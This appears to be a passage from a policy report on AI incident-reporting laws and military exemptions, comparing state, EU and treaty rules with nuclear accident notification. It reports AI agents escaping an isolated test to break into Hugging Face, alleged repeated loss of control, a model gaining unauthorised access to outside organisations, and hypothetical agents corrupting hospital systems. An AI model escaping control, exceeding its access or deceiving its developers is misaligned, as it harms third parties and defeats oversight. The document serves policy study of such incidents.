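The United States has no general federal law on AI incidents, but three states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed that threshold, but that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, wherever the company is based.

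A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

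A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another public-safety authority within 24 hours. According to the code as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to state whether a customer was a government.

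New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists matching kinds of incident. Developers have a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, which begins as soon as they have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

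Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours for reporting. Large developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Most lawyers say the reporting duty starts in January 2027 and compulsory independent audits start in 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the reporting duty to January 2028.

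All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. This exemption depends on who the operator is, regardless of whether secrecy would serve any security purpose, so it covers the Postal Service as fully as the Air Force. It does not cover foreign forces. If an allied army lost control of an American model and dozens of people died, the developer would have to report the incident to California.

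The exclusion is also narrower than it looks, because it appears in the definition of catastrophic risk and not in the reporting duty. Loss of control that causes death or injury counts as a critical safety incident whether or not the risk was catastrophic. As California's act is worded, a developer would therefore have to notify the state if the US Air Force was lawfully using its model and the model escaped control and injured one technician. But the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the Pentagon could prevent such a report by requiring secrecy in its contracts. The armed forces have no duty to report as users, and a developer cannot report an accident that its customer keeps secret from it.

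Other clauses protect information without removing the duty to report. California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Foreign governments are not on that list. Illinois officials must omit from their annual incident report anything that would compromise US national security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers may redact their audit reports for the same reason, and the state's own agencies receive the redacted copy, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

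Federal officials could eventually take over much of this reporting. New York's new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, and Illinois has a similar process. If the federal government set up its own reporting system, the states might learn less about incidents, depending on what federal rules allowed them to see.

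### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. The framework is a template of 29 items, seven of them essential, that governments can use to keep comparable records. It does not require anyone to report, sets no deadline and lets each country choose who receives reports.

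The OECD's template for reporting AI incidents has no national-security exemption and needs none, because it is voluntary. The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm it causes, such as injury or damage to infrastructure, regardless of who operates the system. Its public monitor of incidents reported in the press has a category for government, security and defence. A government could use the OECD's terms to describe a military accident, but the framework does not require it to.

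| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force? | What the exemption turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 | Purpose, though it may not cover models |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 to 15 days | In practice from December 2027 | Purpose |
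| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | No duty to report incidents | None | Binds only states that ratify | Purpose for national security; subject matter for defence |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a public-safety authority if there is imminent danger | Since January 2026 | Operator: the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a state financial regulator | 72 hours | From January 2027 | Operator: the federal government |
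| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, to the emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 2027 or 2028 | Operator, plus information in published reports |
| OECD framework | Anyone a country chooses | None | Voluntary | No exemption |

### Whether one state must warn another

EU law comes closest to requiring states to notify each other. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a national authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, through a procedure that can also alert the other member states. An older law on cybersecurity, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, requires authorities to inform other affected member states, where appropriate, about a significant cyber incident, whether a person or an AI agent caused it. The directive exempts public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, so the exemption depends on who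 the operator is. Neither law gives the United Kingdom or any other non-member a right to a warning.

Some older notification duties would also cover incidents caused by AI, although they were not written for that purpose. If software caused a reactor to melt down near a border, the 1986 convention would require notice just as it would for human error. The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 covers unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, and an AI system could cause such an incident. A general duty to warn under customary law, to the extent that it exists, may extend to other serious harm. None of these rules clearly covers an AI agent that a state's armed forces release by mistake into another country's computers, unless the damage is radioactive, infectious or very severe.

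### What states have promised about military AI

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI, but they do not ask governments to tell others when their military AI goes wrong, and resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Another, a year later, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly also called in 2025 for humans to keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

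More than 50 states, but not China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The endorsing states say their forces should test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. They also undertake to make public their commitment and appropriate information about how they carry it out. That could include a published policy on accidents, but they do not promise to report accidents. The declaration is legally weaker than the nuclear pledges of 1986 because it is expressly non-binding and, unlike those pledges, names no event that would trigger a notice.

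US measures adopted in 2026 mainly concern what companies tell the federal government. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models on national-security grounds, and Anthropic did so. Users in Europe also lost access, and two days later the European Commission was still assessing the effects, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

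In September several companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on advanced AI. Neither the June regime nor the September accord is known to require the US government to warn another country about an AI incident, but both give US officials, including intelligence officials, more of the information they would need to give such a warning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

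In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (ABC7 Los Angeles, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). It later said it had also notified the affected organisations and published an independent report (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

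OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. No warning from the US government to the EU or any other state has come to light. The notice therefore went from a company to a foreign regulator, through a channel that existed because OpenAI sells its products in Europe.

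Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 2(8) may exclude the incident because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. The agents were in a test that was supposed to stay isolated, but they reached a real company. The AI Office would also have to show one of the four listed kinds of harm. None of these issues involves the military exemption, so civilian AI can fall outside a reporting duty without it.

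A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews called the cases the first enforcement test of the Act (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers contest the Act's reach, according to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to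 Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

California learned more by investigating. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, its attorney general alleged that OpenAI officials had told the state they lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this and says it has engaged constructively. Smalley describes the suit as relying on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on SB 53.

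SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. There are no reports of deaths, injuries, or damage near a billion dollars. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developers, and OpenAI could argue that the agents' conduct did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If the agents had broken into a hospital in India instead, no AI law would have required OpenAI or the US government to tell the Indian authorities. If a US intelligence agency had been running the same agents, the EU's exemption would probably have applied too, even though the danger to the hospital would have been the same.

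### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that the two companies' researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

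This was probably not an AI incident under any of the laws above, because the models stayed under control and nobody was harmed, so no incident law appears to have required the companies to report it. It is still useful evidence, because the weaknesses could affect computers in almost every country and the companies had to choose which governments to tell.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day, including the internet company Cloudflare, whose head, Matthew Prince, said it had received a briefing. The AI companies confirmed their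 part three days after the NSA's announcement.

Britain is the only other government that has clearly confirmed it was told. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The official called the discovery new and valid, which suggests that Britain received enough detail to judge it. The official referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. In its public notice, the NCSC cited the American advisory and urged organisations to follow the centre's existing timetable for the switch.

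Germany's cybersecurity agency issued a similar call on 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the Americans had briefed the agency or it was reacting to the NSA's announcement, and whether the EU, Japan, India or any other government knew beforehand.

The announcements gave everyone a remedy without revealing the weakness, much as a navy could tell a neighbouring country to keep people indoors without identifying the submarine. But the warning was confusing. Anthropic had published unrelated research on attacks against the newer standards that same week, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The coordinated statements of 5 December were partly meant to calm people. The US director of national intelligence,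 Jay Clayton, used the occasion to remind companies of their commitments under the White House Accord, and called their cooperation with the federal government essential to national security.

The details were kept secret for good reasons, since a full description could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But secrecy harms some countries more than others. An organisation that uses American standards can follow the NSA's advice without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Russia and China have their own cryptographic standards, and they could not learn from the public warning whether those contain the same weakness.

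## What the nuclear exception supports for an international AI reporting duty

The nuclear exception gives little support for exempting armed forces from an international duty to report AI incidents. In 1986 governments exempted one kind of object, the nuclear weapon, and most of the evidence suggests that they meant the duty to cover military reactors. National-security exemptions for AI usually cover a whole class of users or purposes, so they can apply even when an army runs the same model as a hospital. The nuclear record better supports a narrower protection for secrets, such as limiting the report to a short notice that only a few officials see.

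### Proposals for warning other countries

The most detailed plans concern the United States and China. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a voluntary channel for urgent technical warnings in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

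Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. They note that China left the existing defence telephone link dormant during disputes in 2022 and 2023, and that officials must request a call on it 48 hours ahead. Their plan doesn't exempt military AI, but it gives defence ministries no clear part in sending a warning. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, does include defence ministries. It proposes a standing dialogue with military and non-military subgroups, and the two countries would adapt their defence channels to military AI that operates in the physical world.

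The two governments have since adopted part of this idea. In September 2026 the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's term for AI), and China's State Council confirmed it, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the AI channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

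Days before the announcement, Lim and Kok (2026) described the proposal in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under most AI laws, national security is a reason not to report an incident, but in the proposal they described, it was the reason to report one.

Other proposals involve more countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review that recommends a conditional treaty, calls incident-reporting procedures crucial. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments draft treaty texts now and adopt them quickly when a crisis comes. It cites Chernobyl, after which states accepted binding conventions. Chatham House says Cold War tensions had previously blocked them. The emergencies it considers include ones involving autonomous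 military systems. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, has published a call for hotlines that cover AI incidents and for new notification arrangements when military exercises involve autonomous systems.

Several writers use the 1986 convention itself as a model. The opinion article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* cites nuclear accident treaties as evidence that governments already have the legal tools they need. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the convention alongside treaties on aviation, shipping and health.

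*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says that spread across a border triggers the duty to notify nuclear accidents, regardless of severity, and that the duty applies to any nuclear accident that could spread in this way. Both points need correcting. The release must also be one that could matter for radiological safety in another state, which is a loose test of severity, and the duty does not extend to weapons.

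None of these descriptions mentions that the notification duty leaves out nuclear weapons, and we know of no published comparison between that gap and the security exemptions in AI rules. Any lesson for AI policy from the gap is therefore an inference from the nuclear record, not a position taken in these works.

### The arguments over security exemptions for AI

The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives two reasons for exempting military AI: national security remains each member state's own responsibility under the EU's founding treaty, and public international law is a more suitable framework. The first is a reason for the EU not to regulate armies, but the second, if anything, favours an international reporting duty, because international law has no clear rule on warning other countries about military AI incidents.

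Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed a blanket exemption while the EU was negotiating the Act and wanted governments to justify each exception separately. The groups could cite an October 2020 judgment in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International. The European Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop applying merely because a government acts to protect national security. The legislators adopted the exemption anyway.

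Gomez and colleagues propose excluding no domains, so that severe military incidents stay visible. They concede that governments would in practice handle such incidents through defence channels. Their ten test cases include the Israeli army's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. They recorded the outcome as "discard" and described the case as a test of excluding military applications, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that excludes no domains. The case was also a poor test of accident reporting, because an army's intended use of a targeting system is not an accident.

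Nobody seems to have argued at length for an exemption from a duty to notify other countries of AI incidents, but there is a good case for one. A warning about drifting plutonium won't help anyone cause a second accident, but a warning that AI agents escaped through a particular flaw might help attackers use the same flaw before the victims can fix it. The state may also have been using the system abroad for a secret purpose. If an agent sent to copy files from a foreign ministry damages a hospital by mistake, the state can't report the incident honestly without admitting to spying, whereas a state reporting a warhead fire in its own store has no comparable offence to admit.

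Sceptics also worry that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours talks with China on military AI, acknowledges this view and accepts that China's record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal calls for vigilance. American journalists, courts and company employees might expose a hidden incident in the United States, while one in China stayed secret. But this concern applies to civilian incidents too, so it is an argument against any agreement, not specifically for a military exemption.

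The first argument against exempting the military, also made in 1986, is that an accident does the same harm whether the system is military or civilian. A patient whose operation is cancelled is harmed equally in either case. AI adds the danger that the victim may mistake an accident for an attack. An official who described unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts told DefenseScoop (2024) that people would normally assume a military AI incident was intentional. A government that destroyed another country's equipment by accident might be unable to prove that it was unintentional.

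An early warning would not prove it either, but silence would make the suspicion worse. In this respect a military AI incident is closer to the unexplained events covered by the 1971 US-Soviet agreement than to drifting fallout.

### How closely AI incidents resemble nuclear accidents

Critics have often attacked comparisons between AI and nuclear governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports three objections: states disagree about the risks of advanced AI, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. It rejects the third. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) stresses that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, and that fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA.

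These objections are strongest against an agency that would inspect AI laboratories or count their computers. A duty to warn requires much less, and governments that disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity can still agree that a neighbour should be told about uncontrolled AI agents in its hospitals. For such a duty, the practical differences between software and plutonium matter more than these objections.

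Military and civilian AI are harder to separate than warheads and power stations. Some reactors served both purposes, but nuclear weapons were easy to identify. A company can supply the same AI model to a bank, a clinic and an air force. The US military used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier war, according to the South China Morning Post, and the systems included Maven, software from Palantir that gathers data and recommends operations. Gomez and colleagues warn that a dual-use system may move in and out of a rule's scope as its use changes.

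This overlap makes a military exemption more harmful than in the nuclear case. If a flaw in a commercial model causes an accident on an army network, every civilian customer's copy of the model has the same flaw. Sometimes the tools, permissions or extra training that the army added will cause the accident instead. Those details are more sensitive, and civilians need them less.

Outsiders can easily notice the harm from an AI incident but may struggle to trace its source. Sweden could identify Chernobyl's fallout with instruments because each radioactive substance gives off a recognisable pattern of radiation. A hospital can easily tell that its laboratory system has failed, but the failure carries no similar signature. Gomez and colleagues recount that intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which did not depend on AI, kept their access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered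 them. Compromised updates reached some 18,000 organisations. More than a third of recent AI incidents have no identified developer. France's argument in 1986 that better detection made secrecy pointless is therefore much weaker for AI.

States can define a threshold of cross-border harm, but they can't copy the nuclear one. Distance and wind limit which countries a radioactive release may reach, whereas a model on the internet may reach almost all of them. The condition about borders therefore excludes very little, and the test of severity must mostly determine which incidents are reported. EU financial rules show that regulators can define severity with figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. But a government could then delay its report by counting victims until it was sure they had reached the threshold, much as it could keep measuring radiation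 if the nuclear convention had a fixed dose.

Gomez and colleagues also criticize rules that wait for confirmed harm. They want immediate escalation for a few events, including the theft of a dangerous model's weights and a developer's failure to confirm that it can shut a system down. The International Health Regulations similarly require governments to always give notice of four diseases, including smallpox. For other outbreaks, a government must notify if it answers yes to two of four questions.

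A treaty on AI could combine a short list of that kind with a general rule based on the convention's word "likely". States would give notice when an AI system malfunctions or escapes its operator's control and is likely to endanger life or seriously interrupt an essential service in another country. The rule would cover an incident that made twenty hospitals turn away ambulances, but not one that left a hospital without email for an hour.

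Gomez and colleagues argue that in most civilian incidents the developer sees the first signs, but has the least incentive to report them and cannot see the harm that follows. A treaty would therefore need a domestic rule requiring developers to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one for a single country, under which companies would tell a government agency within 24 hours. On a classified military network, the ministry may hold the logs while the developer sees nothing. Exempting the ministry from the rule would then exempt the only party that knows what happened.

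An AI incident may also involve several countries. For example, a European ministry might run an American company's model on servers in a third country. Unless a treaty says who must report an incident, each government could wait for another to do it. The 1986 convention places the duty on the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility. An AI treaty could place it on the operator's state, and also on the developer's state if that government learns of the danger first.

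### Five designs and three invented cases

All three cases begin with the same harm. AI agents enter the computers of twenty hospitals in a neighbouring country and corrupt their laboratory results. Doctors postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. The hospitals suspect criminals and restore their records from backups, but the agents return through a shared supplier's software. A warning to disconnect that supplier would let the hospitals recover.

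In the first case, a defence ministry was using a commercial model on a classified network to look for flaws in its logistics software, and the agents escaped through a badly configured link. In the second, the ministry had built the model itself and no civilian used it. In the third, a private laboratory lost control of the agents during a test. It told its government the same day, and the government classified the report and ordered the laboratory to stay silent.

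A treaty with the threshold suggested above could protect military secrets in five ways:

- It lists the kinds of AI system that it covers, leaves out military ones and does not mention armed forces, as the 1986 convention does with weapons.
- It exempts certain operators, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies.
- It exempts certain purposes, such as defence and national security, whoever runs the system.
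- It covers everyone but asks only for a short notice, which the recipient must keep confidential except as needed to protect people.
- It exempts military operators, and each state signs a written pledge to report their incidents anyway, with a named recipient, a deadline and a standard form.

| Design | Commercial model on a classified network | Purely military system | Laboratory incident classified afterwards | Likeliest failure |
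|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military systems left off the list | Disputed | No duty | Duty remains | Governments read the list narrowly |
| Exemption by operator | No duty | No duty | Duty remains if the laboratory ran the test itself | Governments bring risky work under military control |
| Exemption by purpose | Probably no duty | No duty | Duty remains if the exemption covers only "exclusively" military uses; doubtful if it covers anything "related to" security | Governments redefine the purpose after the accident |
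| Duty for all, with a short confidential notice | Duty | Duty | Duty | Major powers refuse to join, or join and stay silent |
| Exemption with written pledges | Promised | Promised | Duty remains | Governments keep the promise when it suits them |

The results for the third case assume that the treaty has a clause under which an incident is judged by the facts when it began. Without that clause, a government could take over the laboratory's test the next morning and call it a military project. The laboratory might also owe a report to a foreign regulator, as OpenAI may have owed one after the Hugging Face break-in. If its own government then ordered it to stay silent, the laboratory would have to break one country's law or the other's.

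### Which failures the nuclear record makes likely

A list that does not say whether it covers military use has already led to the dispute predicted in the table, most clearly in Russia's reply to the IAEA about Nyonoksa. The same dispute would arise more often with AI because so many military systems contain commercial models. Drafters could avoid most of these disputes by adding one sentence stating that the duty covers commercial models no matter who runs them.

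An exemption based on the operator is much broader than the nuclear exception. If the 1986 convention had exempted navies, it would have excluded warheads as well as submarine reactors and naval fuel stores, which were involved in most of the known military nuclear accidents since then. A government that cites the convention as a precedent for exempting its whole defence ministry is asking for a broader exemption than the nuclear-weapon states obtained.

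The record is less useful for judging exemptions by purpose. Dual-purpose plants such as Calder Hall show that purposes can overlap, but no known dispute over notice has depended on such an overlap. The record also has no close match for a private laboratory whose government silences it. The Soviet navy hid the leak at Andreyev Bay for four years, but it controlled the site and everyone who worked there. A laboratory has foreign customers, and its employees may resign and talk, so concealment should be harder. Even so, an effective gag could easily last longer than the hours in which the hospitals needed the warning.

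A duty that applies to everyone gives the best result in all three cases, but the history of 1986 suggests that the largest powers would resist it. The bilateral agreements of 1971 and 2007 suggest that a comprehensive duty is more plausible between two rivals that fear each other's mistakes than in a treaty with more than a hundred parties.

Little in the nuclear record supports the fear that a notice will expose important secrets. No known warning about a military nuclear accident has led to an attack or a theft, but there have been few such warnings, and they concerned hardware that nobody could copy from a description. Whoever writes an AI notice would have to take more care not to reveal flaws that others could exploit. In the hospital cases, the notice could read: "Automated intrusions through your laboratory software supplier since 02:00. Disconnect the supplier before restoring records.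 Activity continues." The hospitals could act on this without knowing the model, the mission or the network the agents came from.

A state that warns of plutonium from its own crashed bomber cannot hide whose weapon it was, but it may be able to warn of an AI incident without revealing its role. A cybersecurity agency can already tell a foreign counterpart about an intrusion without explaining how it knows, and the channel Elmgren and Koh propose would exclude questions of blame. A government could use such a message even when its own spies had released the AI agents. But it would lose the chance to show that the damage was an accident, and if the victim later traced the agents, the anonymous warning might look like part of a deception. Admitting responsibility is therefore safer when the operation was lawful and merely secret.

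States are more likely to report an incident too slowly, as Russia did after the Kursk sank, than to disclose something dangerous, and software can cause damage within minutes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A government notice would have come too late to prevent the outage, but many organisations needed days to repair their computers, and accurate instructions helped them. A duty to report AI incidents would often shorten recovery in the same way.

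The nuclear record also gives little reason to rely on pledges to report accidents, though the few accidents that tested such pledges all involved Moscow. Written terms would at least set deadlines and name recipients, which were mostly missing in 1986. A standard form would speed up the first message, but it would not make an embarrassed government willing to send one, as India's silence after its accidental missile launch in 2022 showed.

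The most realistic treaty would combine two of the designs. It would impose a binding duty for commercial models, including those on classified networks, and each state would add a written pledge for purely military systems. The neighbouring hospitals would have a right to a warning in the first and third cases and a specific promise of one in the second. The 1990 treaty between Britain and the Soviet Union made a similar split. Defence ministries would dislike the binding duty, but they could limit the details in the notice, and an army can hardly treat the existence of a commercial model it bought as a military secret.

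The channel that the United States and China are planning could test this approach, but neither government has said whether it will cover military systems. If AI incidents have one channel and military crises have a separate memorandum, officials could disagree about where to report a commercial model that had escaped from a classified network. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process". One solution is to copy the American centre that handles nuclear risk messages, which, according to Elmgren and Koh, has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre organised the same way could take a report from a defence ministry and pass the warning to civilians abroad.
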